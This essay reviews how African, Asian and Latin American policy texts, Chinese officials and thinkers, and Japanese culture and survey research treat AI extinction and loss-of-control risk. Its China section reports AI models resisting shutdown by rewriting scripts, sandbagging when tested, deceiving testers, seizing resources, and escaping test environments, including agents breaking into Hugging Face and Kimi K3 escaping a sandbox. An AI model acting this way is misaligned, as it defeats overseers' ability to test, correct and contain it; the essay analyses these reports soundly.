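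| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | No speeches in sample |
| Uganda | No strategy in sample | Low |

The prominence a country gives safety can depend on the kind of document. Of the nine countries with both kinds of text, four gave safety more prominence in their strategies than in their speeches, and only South Africa did the reverse. Abiy's speeches, for example, are a poor guide to Ethiopia's strategy. The speech ratings are also less reliable, since the 35 texts come from eleven sources, or only about three per source.

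Iluobe and Selvan distinguish between "proximate" and "structural" safety. Proximate safety concerns near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime, which a government can partly address through its own laws. Structural safety concerns longer-term dangers that no country can manage alone, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments overwhelmingly discussed proximate risks and rarely engaged with structural ones in any sustained way.

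This finding is not evidence about extinction. Loss of control is only one item in the structural category, and Iluobe and Selvan link structural safety mainly to power centralization and governance failure in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository puts AI systems that pursue their own goals under a different heading, which Iluobe and Selvan don't match to either of their two categories. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. Iluobe and Selvan cite Kenya's attention to "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms as an example of proximate concern, though both involve the dependence and concentrated power that they elsewhere call structural.

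Morocco is the main exception. According to Iluobe and Selvan, its policy framework and public statements emphasize the risks of advanced AI more than those of any other African country. But their safety rating also covers ethics and governance in general, and they quote no Moroccan text, so it is unclear whether Moroccan officials are worried about losing control of AI or about more familiar risks.

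Iluobe and Selvan also argue that the safety language in African strategies probably exceeds governments' capacity to act on it. This is plausible, since strategies tend to describe aspirations, but the study did not measure capacity, and they rely on other research for this claim. Every strategy except Mauritania's received the top rating, "substantive", for how specific it was about implementation and monitoring, but that rating doesn't show whether a government can carry out its plans.

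A gap between plans and capacity would not be unique to Africa. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information on near misses. High-income countries were better prepared overall, but the sample included only three African countries.

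### India, Japan, Southeast Asia and Latin America

No comparable study appears to examine how Indian, Japanese, Southeast Asian or Latin American strategies treat extinction or loss of control. Several projects cover these regions but measure other things.

The broadest coding study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), covers 74 national strategies from around the world. Its categories include "safe and responsible AI" and "ensure safety and security", but it has none for extinction or loss of control. It excluded strategies that were not in English, including several from Latin America.

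Of the 74 strategies Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support national AI research, 61 aim to build national capacity, and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and 15 include national security. Governments everywhere use these documents mainly to promote AI, so the developmental framing that Iluobe and Selvan found in African documents is normal for a national strategy and is weak evidence about African attitudes in particular. Faveri and Bhasin also list Morocco's strategy as still in progress at the end of 2025, so Iluobe and Selvan must have used a newer document or a different kind of policy framework, which is another reason to be careful with the Moroccan result.

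Semitsu and colleagues compared documents that include a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a Japanese report and a South Korean law. But their category for societal risks combines critical infrastructure, weapons and autonomous agents, so a high score could reflect agreement on any of these. The human experts checked only the comparisons with two American documents.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds the ASEAN guide's seven principles, which include safety, fairness and transparency, similar to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It doesn't count or grade passages. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) examines whether countries have policy frameworks and put them into practice, and names Brazil as one of the few countries in the Global South to do both in several areas. The World Internet Conference's assessment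 includes India, Japan, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Brazil and Mexico, but it measures their readiness to govern AI, not how they describe its dangers.

### What an omission can mean

Many of these documents never mention extinction, which could mean that their writers don't believe in the danger, have never considered it, or think that other governments, international bodies or AI companies should handle it.

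How much an omission reveals depends on how often a worried government would have left the subject out as well. This can be expressed with odds:

odds that a government is unconcerned, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of omission if unconcerned ÷ chance of omission if concerned)

An unconcerned government will nearly always leave extinction out, so its chance of omitting the subject is close to 1. Suppose a concerned government would leave it out of a national development strategy nine times in ten. The ratio of the two chances is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If we began with even odds, the omission would raise the probability that the government is unconcerned only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the document is a set of rules for the most powerful AI models, and a concerned government would omit extinction only one time in five. The ratio is then about 5, and the probability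 rises to 83 percent.

These numbers are invented, but Faveri and Bhasin's study suggests that national strategies are closer to the first case. They drew their categories from patterns they noticed while reading, and neither extinction nor loss of control became one. A few strategies may still mention these risks, perhaps under a general heading such as safety. But if such mentions are rare in every region, their absence from an African strategy is weak evidence of a specifically African view.

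Governments may also leave the risks from the most advanced AI to companies. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they addressed each of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64, and companies' own policies covered the risks from the most advanced AI best. These are one person's ratings, but they suggest that most of the 29 risks are often left out.

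*Astra* (2026) sets out 37 classes of AI risk for India, based on systems used in areas such as schooling, lending and welfare. It excludes existential and catastrophic risks as "speculative in India's current deployment landscape", but adds that the excluded possibilities "merit serious inquiry". It also largely excludes "digital colonialism", the concentration of data and computing power in a few foreign countries. Since that is a common complaint in the Global South, its exclusion suggests that the authors were limiting the list to harms observable in Indian systems, rather than rejecting extinction risk as a Western idea.

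Iluobe and Selvan also suggest that African officials who face shortages of electricity, health care and schools may treat AI safety as a luxury. They find this explanation incomplete, because disinformation and surveillance are already harming Africans. They add that familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, whereas a government that recognizes a more diffuse danger may not know what to do about it. A government document could therefore omit a risk that officials accept is real, because they have no policy to propose.

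Semitsu and colleagues' scoring method can easily hide these distinctions. If either document contains nothing on a topic, the pair automatically scores 0, just as it would if the content were "mostly different". A government that has never discussed a risk therefore looks as far from the British position as one that has rejected it.

Other evidence can help distinguish between the explanations. Officials who reject the danger may say so in speeches or negotiations. Interviews could show whether officials have heard of it. Those who see it as a matter for international cooperation may sign joint statements about it but leave it out of domestic plans.

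Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, all in the African sample, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as did China, India, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil and Chile. The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It is therefore hard to argue that these governments had never encountered the idea or that they rejected it outright. But signing committed them to very little, and some may have signed mainly to secure a place in later talks.

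## China: official texts, scholars and the argument over American warnings

The coded comparisons of Chinese and American documents mostly cover texts from 2024 or earlier. Since then, Chinese officials have described loss of control over AI in growing detail. Yet in September 2026 China's foreign ministry responded to an American essay on the dangers of AI by complaining of fearmongering. Whether these positions conflict depends partly on what the Chinese terms mean.

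### The Chinese vocabulary

*Shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), the imported term for existential risk, literally means "survival risk". Gittings cites examples of its use in a long newspaper review of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and in regular coverage of the Doomsday Clock, which American scientists use to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. Gittings also checked the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign-affairs journals and found only a few articles that touched on global threats of this kind. These journals do not specialize in AI, so the result is weak evidence of how Chinese AI researchers write.

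Searching only for *shengcun fengxian* ("existential risk") would miss important official texts, because Chinese regulators use other terms. They write about threats to "human survival and development" (*renlei shengcun fazhan*) and, more recently, "catastrophic risks" (*zainanxing fengxian*). Official translations can also sound more alarming than the Chinese. In the English version of the State Council's 2023 paper on the crises facing humanity, the survival of civilization is "an existential issue". Gittings points out that the Chinese adjective, *xianshi*, means only "actual" or "realistic", though the passage is still about whether civilization can survive.

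The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an ordinary word that also applies to malfunctioning machines. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote it, proposes defining an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate as people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

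The "or" makes this definition much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It covers even a faulty system that a technician could quickly fix. Li's examples also include terrorists who learn from AI how to build weapons, which English-speaking researchers would normally call misuse. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* may therefore mean something far less drastic than a machine takeover.

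A third word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security". China's main official text on AI risk is called a "safety" framework in English and comes from a committee on "cybersecurity", but the Chinese names of both contain *anquan*. A minister who calls for better AI *anquan* could mean protection against hackers, against AI that escapes human control, or both.

### Three versions of the framework

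The AI Safety Governance Framework is the clearest public record of how official thinking has changed. The standards committee TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Research institutes and companies helped write the latest version, according to the state news agency's release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

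The framework is not law. In a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct.

| Version | Where loss of control appears | What the danger is | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Last item in the list of risks | In the future, AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
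| 2.0 (September 2025) | A governing principle, the list of risks and an appendix on trustworthy AI | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Human control at critical stages, emergency shutdown, regular testing by developers |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | The preface, a governing principle and several categories of risk | Some models already resist shutdown, deceive testers and break out of test environments | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and an appendix on managing AI agents |

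TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control under ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". Its brief technical measures for these risks call for developers to filter training data to prevent discrimination and for AI systems in important sectors to have emergency controls. The committee therefore put the fear of a machine takeover into an official text but proposed little that specifically addressed it.

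In Version 2.0, TC260 went further and made it a principle to prevent any loss of control that could threaten human survival and development, and to keep AI under human control at all times. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that loss of control comes first in the appendix on trustworthy AI, and that the suggested remedies for "extreme situations" include circuit breakers and "one-click control". They quote a Chinese commentary by the law professor Hong Yanqing, who called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes and wrote that it had brought AI's "existential risks", such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, into policy. The language of existential risk had therefore appeared in a commentary on a domestic document as well as in reviews of foreign books.

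Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the revision to faster-than-expected progress in AI, including the arrival of AI agents and small open-source models that anyone can run.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer just predicts loss of control but also describes cases of it, drawn from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to finish a task, and some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 names no company in this passage, but the last case resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

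The earlier versions linked loss of control to AI becoming self-aware, which many people would dismiss as science fiction. TC260 now also describes models that seize permissions and resources, evade safeguards and deceive testers simply because doing so helps them complete a task. This is essentially the instrumental convergence argument, although the passage does not use that term.

The preface adds a version of Good's argument. TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend by repeatedly improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Many Chinese researchers may still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but the regulator's committee now takes the possibility seriously.

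In 2024, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding passage in 2026 also lists threats to human survival and development. Innovation is still the first priority in the 2026 document, however, and its only commitment on catastrophic risks is to study rules that countries could agree on.

### How much the framework reveals

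Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, so listing loss of control doesn't show that it is a high priority. They judge that China's main motive for its binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and they expect this to continue. They also found that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

The framework could also be a diplomatic gesture. Thorbecke argues that version 3.0 was clearly aimed at Western audiences because it appeared in English as well as Chinese. This is weak evidence, since both earlier versions also had official English translations. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese readers, because TC260 had released it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN the following week, and because the first version had quickly led to domestic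 technical standards. Version 3.0 came out at the opening of the same annual event, so its timing also suggests a domestic audience. But this time Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington, and TC260 may have had both audiences in mind.

Official testing is a further check on whether the official texts are sincere, because a text written only for show would not need tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked think tank, updated its safety benchmark in February 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version includes a "frontier safety" category covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

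The quality of this work is uneven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which the academy listed "alignment resistance" and self-awareness as frontier risks. As evidence of self-awareness, the report cited a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. Computers routinely exchange data in forms that people cannot read, so this case is not evidence of self-awareness.

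Xi has since adopted the central phrase. In July 2026 he attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. He told the conference that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 had used almost the same words ten months earlier.

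This is good evidence that the idea has reached the top of the Chinese state, but weaker evidence of what Xi fears, because "human control" could refer to control over AI that outsmarts humans, autonomous weapons or chatbots that produce censored content. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control, and a leader could worry about that without thinking about extinction.

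### The exchange of September 2026

Chinese state media at first reported the American warnings without attacking them. On September 10, two days after Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the website of the *Guangming Daily* carried a report from the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper. Cowhig (2026) translates its headline as a "Doomsday Warning" that AI could destroy humanity if it got out of control. The article said that three Anthropic researchers thought this could happen within the decade, and it included their caveat that the threat was not yet imminent.

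Chinese responses became more critical after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. But according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), Amodei had also presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. On September 14 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. The *Global Times*, which had reported the extinction warning without objection, now attacked the call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic.

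TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on the same day as Guo's rebuke, so the ministry was complaining of fearmongering while a committee under the internet regulator warned that AI might develop beyond human control. The two statements are compatible if Guo was objecting to the American proposal and the accompanying talk of rivalry, rather than to the idea that AI is dangerous. His statement supports that reading because it pairs fearmongering with confrontation and competition, but it is too short to be conclusive.

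Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay the day before. According to the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen was most concerned that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. His next concern was that cyberattacks could make it easier to steal sensitive information. The essay does not mention human extinction. Chen also named the American systems Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

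This essay is a better guide to what worries China's intelligence service than to what Beijing fears, though commentators have treated it as the latter. Chen's ministry deals with espionage and subversion, and an American or British spy chief writing about AI might also begin with foreign hackers and propaganda. The essay does show that a senior official could write about the dangers of AI without addressing extinction, even in a week when it was in the news.

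The American government was no more receptive to a slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from an American think tank (SCSP, 2026), reports that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Chinese state media had accused the Americans of trying to hold China back. Each side suspected that restraint would help the other. When the two presidents met later that month, they agreed to talk about the risks but did not agree to slow down.

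### Warnings from Chinese companies

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave a different reason for China's calm. According to Thorbecke, he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kinds of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Xu accepted that the danger might be real, but his conclusion was nearly the opposite of Amodei's.

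DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent technical paper that calls AI agents' behavior potentially "untrustworthy". This is a narrower concern than extinction. An untrustworthy agent might delete a customer's files or cheat on a test without threatening humanity.

Chinese models have already shown some of the behavior in question. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a closed environment for security testing. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that runs its own tests, had concluded in May that protections against misuse were improving across advanced models while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Chinese regulators and companies therefore need not rely on American warnings to learn about the problem.

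### Scientists

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have joined Western colleagues in warning of loss of control. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the dangers. Its co-authors include three senior figures at Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan, who heads the university's institute for international AI governance. Tsinghua also published a full Chinese translation.

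Zheng Nanning is closer to the country's leadership. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and three months later warned publicly that self-improving AI systems could escape human control. Self-improvement then appeared in the preface to the 2026 framework. This sequence suggests that scientists' concerns can reach official texts, though it doesn't prove that Zheng was responsible. Chinese and foreign scientists also signed a "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025 that called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design.

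None of this is fully independent of the Western discussion. Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote a paper with Hinton and Bengio, so their agreement with the two men adds little new evidence that the danger is real, though it does refute the claim that only Westerners believe in it.

Zeng Yi's warning that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants depends less on particular Western texts. It relies only on the observation that strong creatures often disregard weak ones, which requires no belief in Western religion or philosophy.

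Policy scholars disagree about which historical comparison suits AI risk. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025). Weng argues that ordinary risk management looks only at the process and the result, and neglects both whoever creates the risk and the damage an accident can pass on to later generations. The paper proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and backup systems. Weng calls this "bottom-line thinking", a common phrase in Chinese politics, but an American safety engineer would recognize most of the proposals.

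Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University reject nuclear comparisons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (苏 and 贾, 2025). They argue that AI and nuclear technology differ in their properties and in how they cause harm, and that people who borrow from Cold War arms control tend to reduce the problem to two superpowers and overlook everyone else. They still want global cooperation on AI safety, so their argument is about how to govern the risk rather than whether it exists. Their criticism also applies to much American writing, including the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war.

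### Philosophers

Some Chinese philosophers depart further from the American debate. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake" (quoted in Bertrand, 2026, *What's left for us after AI?*). Many Western researchers see giving AI these values as the solution, because they expect an AI that shares them to protect people.

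Zeng's ant example could support Zhao's conclusion. People have valued their own comfort and power above the lives of other species, and an AI system that learned its values from human conduct might treat humans the same way. Developers could try to teach it people's ideals instead, but this would work only if they could separate those ideals from how people have behaved.

Zhao's view is relevant to whether the content of AI risk discourse is Western-centric. He challenges a common Western remedy but not the fear behind it, since calling the remedy a suicidal mistake assumes that AI could destroy us. Zhao also warns that people might be able to fight the bad consequences of AI and still "die of all the good things AI creates". This resembles the passive loss of control described in the Singapore Consensus.

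Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the greatest problem is that humans are becoming like machines, rather than the reverse. Bertrand traces this worry to the *Zhuangzi*, a Taoist classic from more than two thousand years ago. In one story, an old gardener who waters his vegetables by hand refuses a labor-saving device. He knows about such machines but believes that people who use them acquire a "machine-heart" and begin to scheme and calculate.

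Bertrand also suggests that Westerners fear AI partly because they regard intelligence as what makes them human. For Confucian thinkers it is *ren*, or benevolence, so a more intelligent machine threatens their idea of humanity less. This could explain why some people find AI humiliating, but it does not refute the claim that AI is dangerous, because a machine could kill people without threatening their self-image. Good's argument also requires only that machines become more capable than people, whatever makes people human.

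The "machine-heart" is not peculiar to China either. In 1829 the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle complained that people had grown "mechanical in head and in heart". Chinese thinkers also disagree with one another. Bertrand quotes Zhu Songchun, head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, who hopes to "set a heart for machines", an ambition that is hard to reconcile with Zhao's warning. Since the same tradition can inspire both positions, it does not by itself determine how worried a Chinese thinker is about AI.

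### Four explanations for the different tone

The Chinese government acknowledges that AI could escape control, so the remaining difference is fairly narrow. Chinese officials rarely mention extinction, usually present loss of control as manageable, and reject American calls to slow down.

Trust in state control is the simplest explanation. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. According to The Straits Times' report on Chinese scepticism, Beijing could respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to discuss loss of control openly, propose practical remedies and sound calm when they address their own citizens. The frameworks' circuit breakers and emergency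 plans fit this well. So does the state radio website 央广网's account of version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which says that better testing will make risks visible and manageable.

It is harder to trust an off switch when models disable their shutdown scripts, as TC260 itself reports. The party's interest in control could also make it more worried than other governments, because it has more control to lose. Trust in the state therefore explains the calm tone of the official texts, but not why loss of control gets more attention in each new version.

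If Chinese commentators suspect that safety talk protects an American lead, their reactions should depend on who gives a warning and what they want China to do about it. Coverage in September fit this prediction. The *Global Times* reported the researchers' fear of extinction neutrally on September 10 but was hostile when it covered Amodei's slowdown. The same kind of danger was acceptable as a reason for cooperation when the warning came from the UN, whose scientific panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents' break-in a week after Guo's rebuke. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a local broadcaster's article about the brief, asks in its headline how countries can work together to hold the line.

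There is also direct evidence of the suspicion. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, quotes no official but cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account warned before the summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. TC260's 2024 and 2026 frameworks both list as an AI risk that certain countries may use export restrictions to cut off the supply of chips and software. When state television interviewed Wen about version 3.0, the interviewer noted that the American company heads who wanted a slowdown had also called China's progress in AI a risk to American security.

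The suspicion would be reasonable even if Amodei's fears were sincere. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would leave the United States ahead, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), an American legal analysis, assumes that China will never agree to permanent second place. This explanation would fail if Beijing also rejected a proposal that let China catch up first, or one from a country with no lead to protect. It also does not fully explain why the students at Tsinghua and Peking University doubted in 2024 that AI threatened humanity, since most of them thought that safe development required cooperation with the United States.

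If culture explained Chinese attitudes to AI risk, we would expect them to change slowly and to appear even among people with no stake in the rivalry with America. Liu's worry about mechanized humans fits, since it has ancient precedents and is unrelated to export controls. But Zhao and Zeng, from the same culture, think AI could be fatal. The official position has also changed faster than Chinese culture presumably did, with loss of control moving from the end of a list to the preface in two years. Tradition may influence which questions philosophers find interesting, but it explains little about the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei.

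Limits on public debate should produce a gap between what specialists write and what the public hears, and there is some evidence of one. The state radio website's article on version 3.0 says that China wants AI to be controllable but never mentions that AI might escape human control. Gittings also found that, after the State Council's 2023 paper, official commentators passed over its bleak opening and returned to familiar themes such as opposing hegemony.

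But extinction is clearly not a forbidden subject. The *Global Times* put it in a headline, and *China Daily*, a state-run English-language newspaper, said in 2025 that AI might become self-aware and try to break free of human control. The limits probably matter more for what people can demand. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking their government for rules to slow AI down. A Chinese engineer who organized such a letter would be opposing a national priority, so few may try, however worried they are. Censorship orders or deleted posts about AI risk would be much better evidence for this explanation than silence, because Chinese engineers who weren't worried would also be silent.

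Of the four explanations, suspicion best fits the September exchange, and trust in state control best explains the style of the frameworks. Both can apply at once, since a suspicious official who also believes China can manage the danger has even less reason to accept a slowdown on American terms.

Eric Xu's remark suggests that Chinese developers may be calmer because their systems have not yet frightened them. If so, concern should grow as Chinese models improve, regardless of changes in culture, censorship or relations with Washington. Kimi K3, which escaped from its test environment, is an early example of a Chinese model that could cause such concern. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many Westerners realize, and that they miss it partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different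 terms.

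## Japan, and whether culture explains the differences

Japan is a better test of the cultural explanation than China. In Pew's 2025 poll, the Japanese were much less concerned about AI than Americans were. Japan is an American ally with a free press, so neither suspicion of American motives nor censorship is likely to explain the difference. A popular explanation is that Americans grew up with stories about murderous machines and the Japanese with stories about friendly ones.

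### Frankenstein and Astro Boy

In Jewish legend, a rabbi makes a clay servant called a golem, which runs amok in some versions. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) kills people its maker loves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, artificial workers rebel and wipe out almost all of humanity.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the themes of 300 works, mostly Western and in English, into four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. The hope for longer lives is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, freedom from work with the fear of becoming redundant, the fulfilment of desires with the fear that people will no longer need one another, and power over others with the fear that AI will rise up against people. An opinion article in Asia Times presents the popular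 version of the cultural argument, tracing Western dread of runaway AI largely to science fiction from the 1980s.

Japan's best-known fictional robots are heroes and companions. Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka created in 1951, has human emotions and fights crime and injustice. Doraemon is a robot cat from the future who looks after a hapless schoolboy.

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) describes the religious background to this contrast. Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid idols, and in Genesis God makes humans in his own image, so anyone who builds a humanlike machine may seem to usurp God's role. In Shinto, Japan's original religion, spirits can inhabit stones and trees, and perhaps robots. Buddhism denies that people have a permanent soul, which makes the line between people and machines less important. The Japanese robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura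 wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren".

In the strongest version of the cultural explanation, religious ideas could survive as habits of thought and familiar plots even if nobody in modern Japan believes these doctrines. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto to explain their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in such spirits. An American who reads about an AI system that resists being switched off already knows a story in which this ends badly, while a Japanese reader might think of Doraemon, a friendly robot cat.

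Japanese fiction also contains machine catastrophes. Tezuka, who created Japan's most famous friendly robot, wrote one in the "Future" volume of *Phoenix*, from the late 1960s. In it, people live in underground cities governed by supercomputers, and their obedience to two computers in a dispute leads to a nuclear war that destroys every city and nearly ends humanity. In the 2020 film *AI Collapse*, a medical AI system starts sorting people by whether they should live or die.

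A single film can combine both themes. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. A viewer could find the robot comforting and still think that technology had ruined the country.

Western fiction also has kind machines, such as the robot that protects a boy in *Terminator 2*. The two traditions may differ in how often robots turn on people, but Cave and Dihal's mostly English-language collection can't show whether they do.

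### Whether the Japanese like robots more

If the cultural explanation is right, Japanese people should feel warmer toward robots than Westerners do. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 467 people from seven countries. Participants rated their agreement with fourteen statements, such as "I would feel relaxed talking with robots", from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores on three subjects. Higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

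| Country | Participants | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealing with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Britain | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |

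Americans, who supposedly learned to fear robots from films like The Terminator, were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. The Japanese were the most negative about emotions in interactions with robots, but only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant, and barely so. The published test statistics imply that nationality accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in attitudes to interaction, after allowing for gender and recruitment, and for 3 to 4 percent on the other two subjects. The small Mexican sample probably contributed much of the 14 percent.

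About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest came from universities. The fans were less negative about robots, and they made up 60 percent of the Japanese sample but 38 percent of the German one. The national averages may therefore make Japan look friendlier to robots than it is.

The paper scores robot fans and others separately, but the labels in that table are in the wrong order. If they are rearranged to reproduce the national averages, Japanese non-fans score 3.17 on robots' influence on society, where higher scores are more negative. That is almost as negative as the Germans, at 3.25, while the Americans score 2.40. These groups were small, however, with 54 Japanese and 22 Americans.

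To avoid sampling from robot fan clubs, MacDorman and colleagues surveyed university staff, 479 at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Because participants might give the answers they thought their culture expected, the researchers also used implicit association tests. In one test, participants used two keys to sort pictures of robots, people, weapons and harmless objects as fast as they could. If someone is faster when robots and weapons share a key than when people and weapons do, researchers infer that the person associates weapons more strongly with robots than with people.

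The Osaka sample was 95 percent male, so the fairest comparison is between men. Both Japanese and American men clearly preferred people to robots, averaging −1.76 and −2.23 respectively on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots). On a scale of warmth toward robots from −5 to +5, Japanese men averaged 0.94 and American men 0.42.

The paper gives large effect sizes for these differences, including a correlation of 0.79 for the preference question. They don't fit its own test statistics. For a comparison of two groups, the correlation *r* follows from the test statistic *F* and the degrees of freedom *df*, which depend on the sample size:

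*r*² = *F* / (*F* + *df*)

Nationality accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in preference (*r* is about 0.18, calculated from *F* = 16.19 and *df* = 458) and 2 percent of the variation in warmth.

The implicit tests showed no difference between the countries in how strongly people associated robots with pleasant words. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with people. The Americans did so more strongly, which supports the cultural explanation, but nationality accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the similarities were more striking than the differences.

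Japan may have so many robots for economic reasons. Japanese companies that automated their factories usually retrained workers instead of dismissing them, so robots posed less of a threat to jobs. The government also saw robots as a way to care for an aging population without bringing in many foreign workers. These reasons could lead a country to adopt robots even if its people didn't particularly like them.

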